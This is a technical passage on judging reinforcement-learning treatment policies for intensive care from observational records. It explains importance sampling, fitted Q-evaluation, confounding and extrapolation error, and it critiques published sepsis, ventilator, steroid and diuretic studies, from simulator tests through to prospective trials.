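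The one remaining warning sign is the average weight before normalization. This average is 1 if the clinicians' policy covers every action the new policy would take. Here it is 0.9 because the records contain no example of the new policy's choice for a tenth of patients. Studies could easily report this average alongside the effective sample size.

Finding the lowest mortality where clinicians' doses match a policy's is weak evidence for that policy, as the same 1,000 patients show. Mortality is 3 percent among untreated patients, whose care matched the never-treat policy, and 40 percent among treated patients. A plot of mortality against distance from the policy would appear to strongly support never treating, even though following that policy would cause 60 more deaths per 1,000 patients than clinicians' care.

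Many studies have examined how patient outcomes vary with the difference between clinicians' decisions and the model's. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* describes AIVE, a system that controls ventilation as patients wake from general anaesthesia. The paper reports that outcomes were worse when clinicians' settings differed more from the model's.

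Unrecorded decisions can also make treatment look too good. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained sepsis policies that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians gave vasopressors only about 40 percent of the time on average, and much less often in the last 10 hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families and physicians often decide together to stop extraordinary measures, and that the training data did not include these decisions.

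Nanayakkara and colleagues tried another algorithm, a different sampling scheme and several ways of combining networks, and the recommendations hardly changed. The recommendations are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one algorithm. They could still reflect an error in the records, since every version was trained on the same records.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids long products of ratios by learning values for the new policy. It trains a new network in rounds, each time fitting a function $f$ to targets from the previous round:

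$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\Big[\big(r + \gamma\, Q_k(s', \pi(s')) - f(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The method differs from Q-learning only in using the policy's choice $\pi(s')$ instead of the maximum over next actions. If the network trains on patients whom the policy never learned from, this change removes one source of overestimation. In the earlier example with 25 equally good actions, repeated maximisation raised the first value by about 0.8. An evaluation on separate patients also has chance errors, but they are unrelated to the policy's choices, so they cancel on average.

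The evaluation is much less useful for dose 4, because its targets require $Q_k(s', \text{dose } 4)$ and the evaluation patients received only doses 0, 1 and 2. A line fitted to their data predicts 0.9 for dose 4, as the first line did. Fitted Q-evaluation is therefore subject to extrapolation error whenever the policy chooses treatments outside the evaluation data, as probably happened with Double DQN's ventilator settings.

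Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by using importance weights to correct the fitted values. For a single decision, each patient contributes

$$\hat V(s) + \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\big(r - \hat Q(s,a)\big).$$

The term in brackets is the model's error for the treatment the patient actually received. If the fitted values are too high for a treatment that clinicians sometimes gave, this term lowers the estimate. For dose 4 the weight is 0 for every patient, so the correction never applies and the estimate stays at 0.9. The method is robust to a bad value model or bad estimates of the clinicians' probabilities, but it can't make up for treatments missing from the data.

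A simple way to check any fitted model is to have it evaluate the clinicians' policy, whose results are already in the data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used CQL to choose daily steroid doses for 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV. Fitted Q-evaluation gave an average value of 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for clinicians. Both estimates exceed 1, the highest value that survival alone can produce when the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death.

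The study also tested a version with small daily rewards for improvements in SOFA and blood sugar. These add at most 0.15 a day, or 1.05 over the seven days of records. Since 38.6 percent of patients died, the final reward averages $0.614 - 0.386 = 0.228$, so the clinicians' value can't exceed about 1.28. The real limit is lower, because gains in SOFA one day often cancel losses on another. Unless the study calculated its rewards differently from its description, the evaluation overestimated the clinicians' results by at least 0.56, more than five times the learned policy's reported advantage of 0.10.

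Part of this error may be common to both policies and cancel in the difference, but this is not guaranteed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the learned policy, 1.91 to 1.96, reflects only chance variation, so it does not account for this error. Zhang and colleagues call the policy "hypothesis generating".

They also report that patients with higher estimated values survived more often. Those estimates came from a separate model of the care patients actually received, so this result shows that the model can separate sicker patients from healthier ones, but not that the learned policy would raise survival.

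### The AI Clinician and its critics

In a 2018 paper, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI Clinician's policy by weighted importance sampling on a second, independent group of patients and reported that its value was reliably higher than the clinicians'. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) questioned the claim and examined what the system would recommend for individual patients, which an average score can conceal. Gottesman and colleagues, a group that included Komorowski, described broader problems with judging treatment policies from observational records. In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues published a longer explanation of their method, which can answer questions about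 the procedure, but only new evidence could show whether patients would have done better under the learned policy.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined how much such conclusions depend on the evaluation. They ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on the MIMIC-III sepsis task, varying the algorithm, the reward and the estimator. The rankings changed considerably, and under some combinations a random policy scored higher than reinforcement learning. Choosing vasopressor doses at random is very unlikely to help patients, so these results are stronger evidence about the estimators than about treatment.

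The paper also shows that the published scores have little in common. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, Raghu and colleagues used a doubly robust method, and others used a direct method that relies on a fitted model. As Luo and colleagues define it, the direct method uses values for the clinicians' policy, so it scores the learned policy as if it made only the current choice and clinicians made all later ones. Fitted Q-evaluation scores the learned policy as if it made every later choice too.

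Luo and colleagues removed one state variable, the fluid given over four hours, because it was already part of the action. If it stays in the state, a model of the clinicians' behaviour can predict their decision directly from it, which pushes the estimated probabilities towards 0 and 1 and distorts every importance weight. They also replaced 90-day mortality with death in hospital, which they considered more closely tied to the treatment decisions.

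One recommendation is to compare every learned policy with a random policy and with a model that imitates clinicians, which takes almost no extra work. If the random policy scores well, the evaluation has failed, regardless of the learned policy's score.

### Choosing among candidate policies

Researchers usually train several policies with different penalties, thresholds and networks, then keep the one with the best score, which introduces maximisation bias again. Suppose 20 policies all have a true survival rate of 90 percent, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 93.7 percent. A final test of the chosen policy on data from new patients removes this excess, but only if nobody uses the result to choose another policy.

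In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) compared evaluation methods for choosing among candidate policies. They used a sepsis simulation, where they could check each method's rankings against the policies' true performance. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the candidates best but took the most computation, so they proposed first discarding poor candidates with a method that needs less computation.

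Ranking policies is easier than estimating their values, since an error that affects all candidates equally doesn't change their order. But extrapolation error tends to grow with a policy's distance from the data, so it can differ between candidates and change their ranking. In Yousuf and colleagues' ventilator study, ranking by estimated value alone would select the policy with the worst coverage.

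Comparing two policies directly can avoid some uncertainty. In their analysis of data releases, Lee and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the records may determine the difference between two policies' values even when they determine neither value. For example, if both policies treat patients with incomplete records identically, the uncertainty about those patients cancels. This favours policies that depart from clinicians' decisions only where there is good reason to.

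### A careful pipeline for diuretics

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed around these problems. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete salt and water, which relieves breathlessness caused by fluid in the lungs. The data covered 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine by patients who had needed extra oxygen. The researchers developed the policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 admissions from 2019.

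The policy makes one decision a day, for up to eight days: give a loop diuretic or don't. Each day runs from 6 a.m., just before most ward rounds, and the model pairs each decision with measurements from the previous window. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive at discharge or after eight days and −100 if not. The method works as follows:

1. Split the development data into training and validation patients in 10 different ways.
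2. Group the patients' conditions into between 20 and 160 states, treating the grouping itself as something to choose.
3. Estimate how often clinicians gave diuretics in each state.
4. Train policies with a BCQ restriction and a penalty for uncertain state-action pairs. Choose the settings that do well across all 10 splits, then retrain on the whole development set.
5. Test the final policy on the 2019 patients.

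Before the final test, the policy leaves the decision to clinicians in every state where the choice of treatment seems to make little difference. The chosen version did this in 36 of 60 states, recommended what most clinicians did in 22, and differed from the majority in two. In those two states, it always recommended a diuretic, which clinicians gave about a third of the time.

| | All 2019 stays | Stays that included either of the two states |
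|---|---|---|
| Number of stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |
| Estimated mortality, clinicians | 6.22% | 3.80% |
| Estimated mortality, learned policy | 5.70% | 2.22% |
| Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) |

The effective sample sizes are far larger than in most sepsis studies. The weights stay moderate because there are only two options a day, for at most eight days, and the learned policy often defers to clinicians. Its choices differed from the clinicians' on 21 percent of days, slightly less often than clinicians differed from one another. As a basic check, the evaluation also estimated mortality under the clinicians' policy at 6.2 percent, which matched the true rate.

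The result for all patients is borderline. The paper reports a p-value of 0.03 from a one-sided test, but the 95 percent interval includes a small increase in mortality. Nearly all of the estimated gain seems to come from the two states. A reduction of 0.52 percentage points across all 6,805 stays corresponds to about 35 fewer deaths, and a reduction of 1.58 points across the 2,152 stays involving those states corresponds to about 34.

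The whole case therefore depends on whether treated and untreated patients in those two states were comparable. Patients in these states were older than average and had signs of both excess fluid and mild kidney impairment. If doctors withheld diuretics from the frailest for reasons the records omit, diuretics will look more effective than they are. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding may remain and describe retrospective evaluation as a preliminary step towards prospective studies.

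Without the pipeline's deferral to clinicians, every policy had an effective sample size below 10 percent of the validation patients, too small for a reliable evaluation. With deferral but only one data split and one way of grouping patients, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.46 percent, higher than the clinicians'. A team that happened to use that split could have reported a very different result.

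### Testing in other hospitals

External validation tests the finished policy on patient records from another hospital or database. It can reveal that a policy has learned patterns peculiar to one place. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* describes VentAI, which chooses ventilator settings every four hours. Its estimated return was 83.3 on the first data set and 84.1 on the second, which contained 25,086 episodes of ventilation. The physicians' return was 51.1.

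Two almost equal scores make a fluke in one database unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against errors that both databases share, such as confounding. In Zhang and colleagues' steroid study, the estimated value of the clinicians' policy was implausibly high in the second database too. It was 1.71, although the maximum possible with 32.3 percent mortality was about 1.40 under the study's rewards.

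Data from another hospital is most useful for testing a policy when doctors there treat patients differently from the doctors in the training data. If the new hospital's doctors sometimes give dose 4, researchers can compare the predicted 0.9 with those patients' outcomes, which tests the extrapolation directly. An average score for the whole hospital can hide this comparison.

A recent example is VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings and learns from intensivists' preferences. Researchers in South Korea and the United States published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, they developed it on 3,002 adults, then tested it on 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

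Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, after weighting to make the groups more comparable. The Seoul result comes from a much smaller group of patients. VentPilot also scored higher than clinicians in a separate fitted Q-evaluation.

The system didn't guide treatment for any patient in either group. Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, notes that treatment may have matched the algorithm more often in patients who were easier to manage. Weighting can correct for measured differences, so the comparison is better than a plain plot of mortality against distance, but it doesn't show how many of the extra days were due to the settings themselves.

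### Testing on simulated patients

Researchers can run the learned policy on simulated patients, whose later states depend on its decisions. They can then measure overestimation directly by subtracting the return the policy obtains from the return predicted for it. These closed-loop tests also include the shift in states that occurs when the policy's decisions differ from the clinicians'.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulator of this kind from MIMIC-III sepsis records. It tracks six physiological variables under three continuous treatments. Equations based on known physiology provide the basic response, and a neural network learns what the equations miss. The time between decisions can vary instead of being fixed at four hours. Each simulated patient comes from the records of one real patient.

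For the offline experiments, the researchers trained a policy online in the simulator for each patient and recorded its decisions as data. They then trained DQN, CQL and a guarded version of CQL on these data without further trials, and tested the resulting policies on 10 held-out simulated patients. "Population" policies learned from other patients' data, while "individual" policies learned from data on the patient they later treated. The table shows the SOFA score after 96 hours, where lower is better, and the percentage of time with lactate below 4 millimoles per litre.

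| Algorithm | Final SOFA, population | Final SOFA, individual | Safe lactate, population | Safe lactate, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9.34 ± 0.92 | 7.81 ± 1.01 | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| CQL | 6.98 ± 1.18 | 6.55 ± 0.90 | 84.1% | 99.0% |
| Guarded CQL | 7.06 ± 0.97 | 5.82 ± 1.02 | 89.6% | 99.9% |
| Policy that produced the data | – | 5.16 ± 0.85 | – | 100% |

Pessimism made a large difference. The final SOFA score under the population policy from CQL was 2.4 points lower than under the one from DQN, a gap about twice the spread between patients. None of the algorithms matched the policy that produced their data, the same failure Fujimoto and colleagues found in simulated robots. Since the original policy was good, simply imitating it might have been hard to beat.

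Wang and colleagues also measured how far each individual policy's states and treatments were from the nearest recorded ones. DQN's were furthest, with many extreme cases, and guarded CQL's were closest. The individual results follow the same order, which supports extrapolation error as the explanation. For the population policies, guarded CQL did no better than ordinary CQL on SOFA. With only 10 patients, small differences are weak evidence.

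The result also depends on the data coming from a trained policy instead of clinicians. That policy acted only on the simulator's state variables, so no hidden factors influenced its decisions. The experiment therefore tests distribution shift without the confounding that a hospital's records would add.

A simulator can also be wrong about the treatments in dispute. Each of MedGym's individual models learns from a single patient, who received only one course of treatment. If that patient never received a high dose of vasopressor, the model simulates the response to one using the general equations and extrapolation. In one example, the individual model followed the patient's real trajectory much more closely than a model of the whole population did, but it had trained on that trajectory. When trained on only the first 70 percent, it still captured the main trends in the rest.

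Chang and Kuo, in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, use a simulator that finds similar recorded patients who received the chosen action and draws the next state from what happened to them. Clinicians can inspect this more easily than a neural network. But if nobody received the action, the simulator has no patients to draw from and must guess its effect, as a value function must.

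Testing a policy in the same kind of simulator used to train it, as Yan and colleagues did, is an even weaker check. A simulator that another team built from different data or from physiology provides a more independent test.

### From silent tests to trials

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a policy in six stages. Researchers first check that the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense, then whether the records can support the comparison. Next, they estimate the policy's value and test how well the estimates hold up under plausible changes, such as different rewards or patient groups. Prospective studies follow, and monitoring continues after a hospital adopts the policy. A good result at one stage doesn't replace the evidence needed from an earlier one. For example, agreement between several estimators can't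 correct confounding that they all share.

The tests differ in which causes of overestimation they can expose.

| Test | Chance errors | Treatments missing from the records | Missing reasons for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own Q-values | no | no, unless values are impossible | no |
| Importance sampling on new patients | yes, if the effective sample is large | only through warning signs such as low average weights | no |
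| Fitted Q-evaluation on new patients | mostly | no, unless values are impossible | no |
| Another hospital's records | yes | yes, if that hospital used the treatments | only if its reasons differ or are recorded |
| An independent simulator | yes | yes, if its responses are realistic | only if it includes the hidden cause |
| A randomised trial | yes, if large enough | yes, if patients receive the treatments | yes |

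A silent trial is the least risky prospective study. The system runs on current patients, but the treating clinicians don't see its recommendations. The system can't use measurements that haven't been taken yet, so a policy that relied on misdated data may start to give strange advice. Researchers can also see how often the policy would depart from current care and ask clinicians to judge those cases. A silent trial can't measure the policy's value, because the patients' outcomes result from the clinicians' decisions.

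When clinicians see the advice, they may accept, change, delay or ignore it. Zhao points out that the trial then tests a joint policy of human and machine. Doctors may reject a dangerous recommendation before it does harm, but this also hides the value overestimate behind it. Trials therefore need to record every override and what the system had recommended.

Researchers can randomise low-risk decisions repeatedly. In a micro-randomised trial, they randomise at each step whether a person receives an intervention, such as a message encouraging exercise. Unrecorded reasons therefore can't affect the choice, and because the probabilities are known exactly, importance sampling doesn't need a model of anyone's behaviour. Researchers couldn't randomise high-risk decisions, such as giving high doses of vasopressor, this freely.

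Reinforcement learning has reached patients in small studies. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) evaluated RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses. It learned using hospital records and a model of how patients respond. After simulations and blinded expert reviews, they tested it in a feasibility trial with 16 hospital patients, whose average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre.

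The trial had no control group. Glucose often falls in hospital as diet and treatment improve, so the drop can't show how much RL-DITR contributed or whether doctors alone would have done as well. Sixteen patients are also too few to reveal uncommon harms. But blood glucose responds to insulin within hours, so it is much easier to start by testing policies for insulin dosing than policies for sepsis treatment, which are judged by survival.

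Detecting a change in mortality requires a large trial. A two-group trial with 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level would need about 65,000 hospital stays to detect the diuretic policy's estimated reduction from 6.22 to 5.70 percent. A trial limited to stays like those with the two disputed states, where estimated mortality falls from 3.80 to 2.22 percent, would need about 3,700. If clinicians followed the advice only half the time and the benefit halved as a result, that number would rise to about 16,500. A trial planned around an overestimated benefit will be too small to detect the real one.
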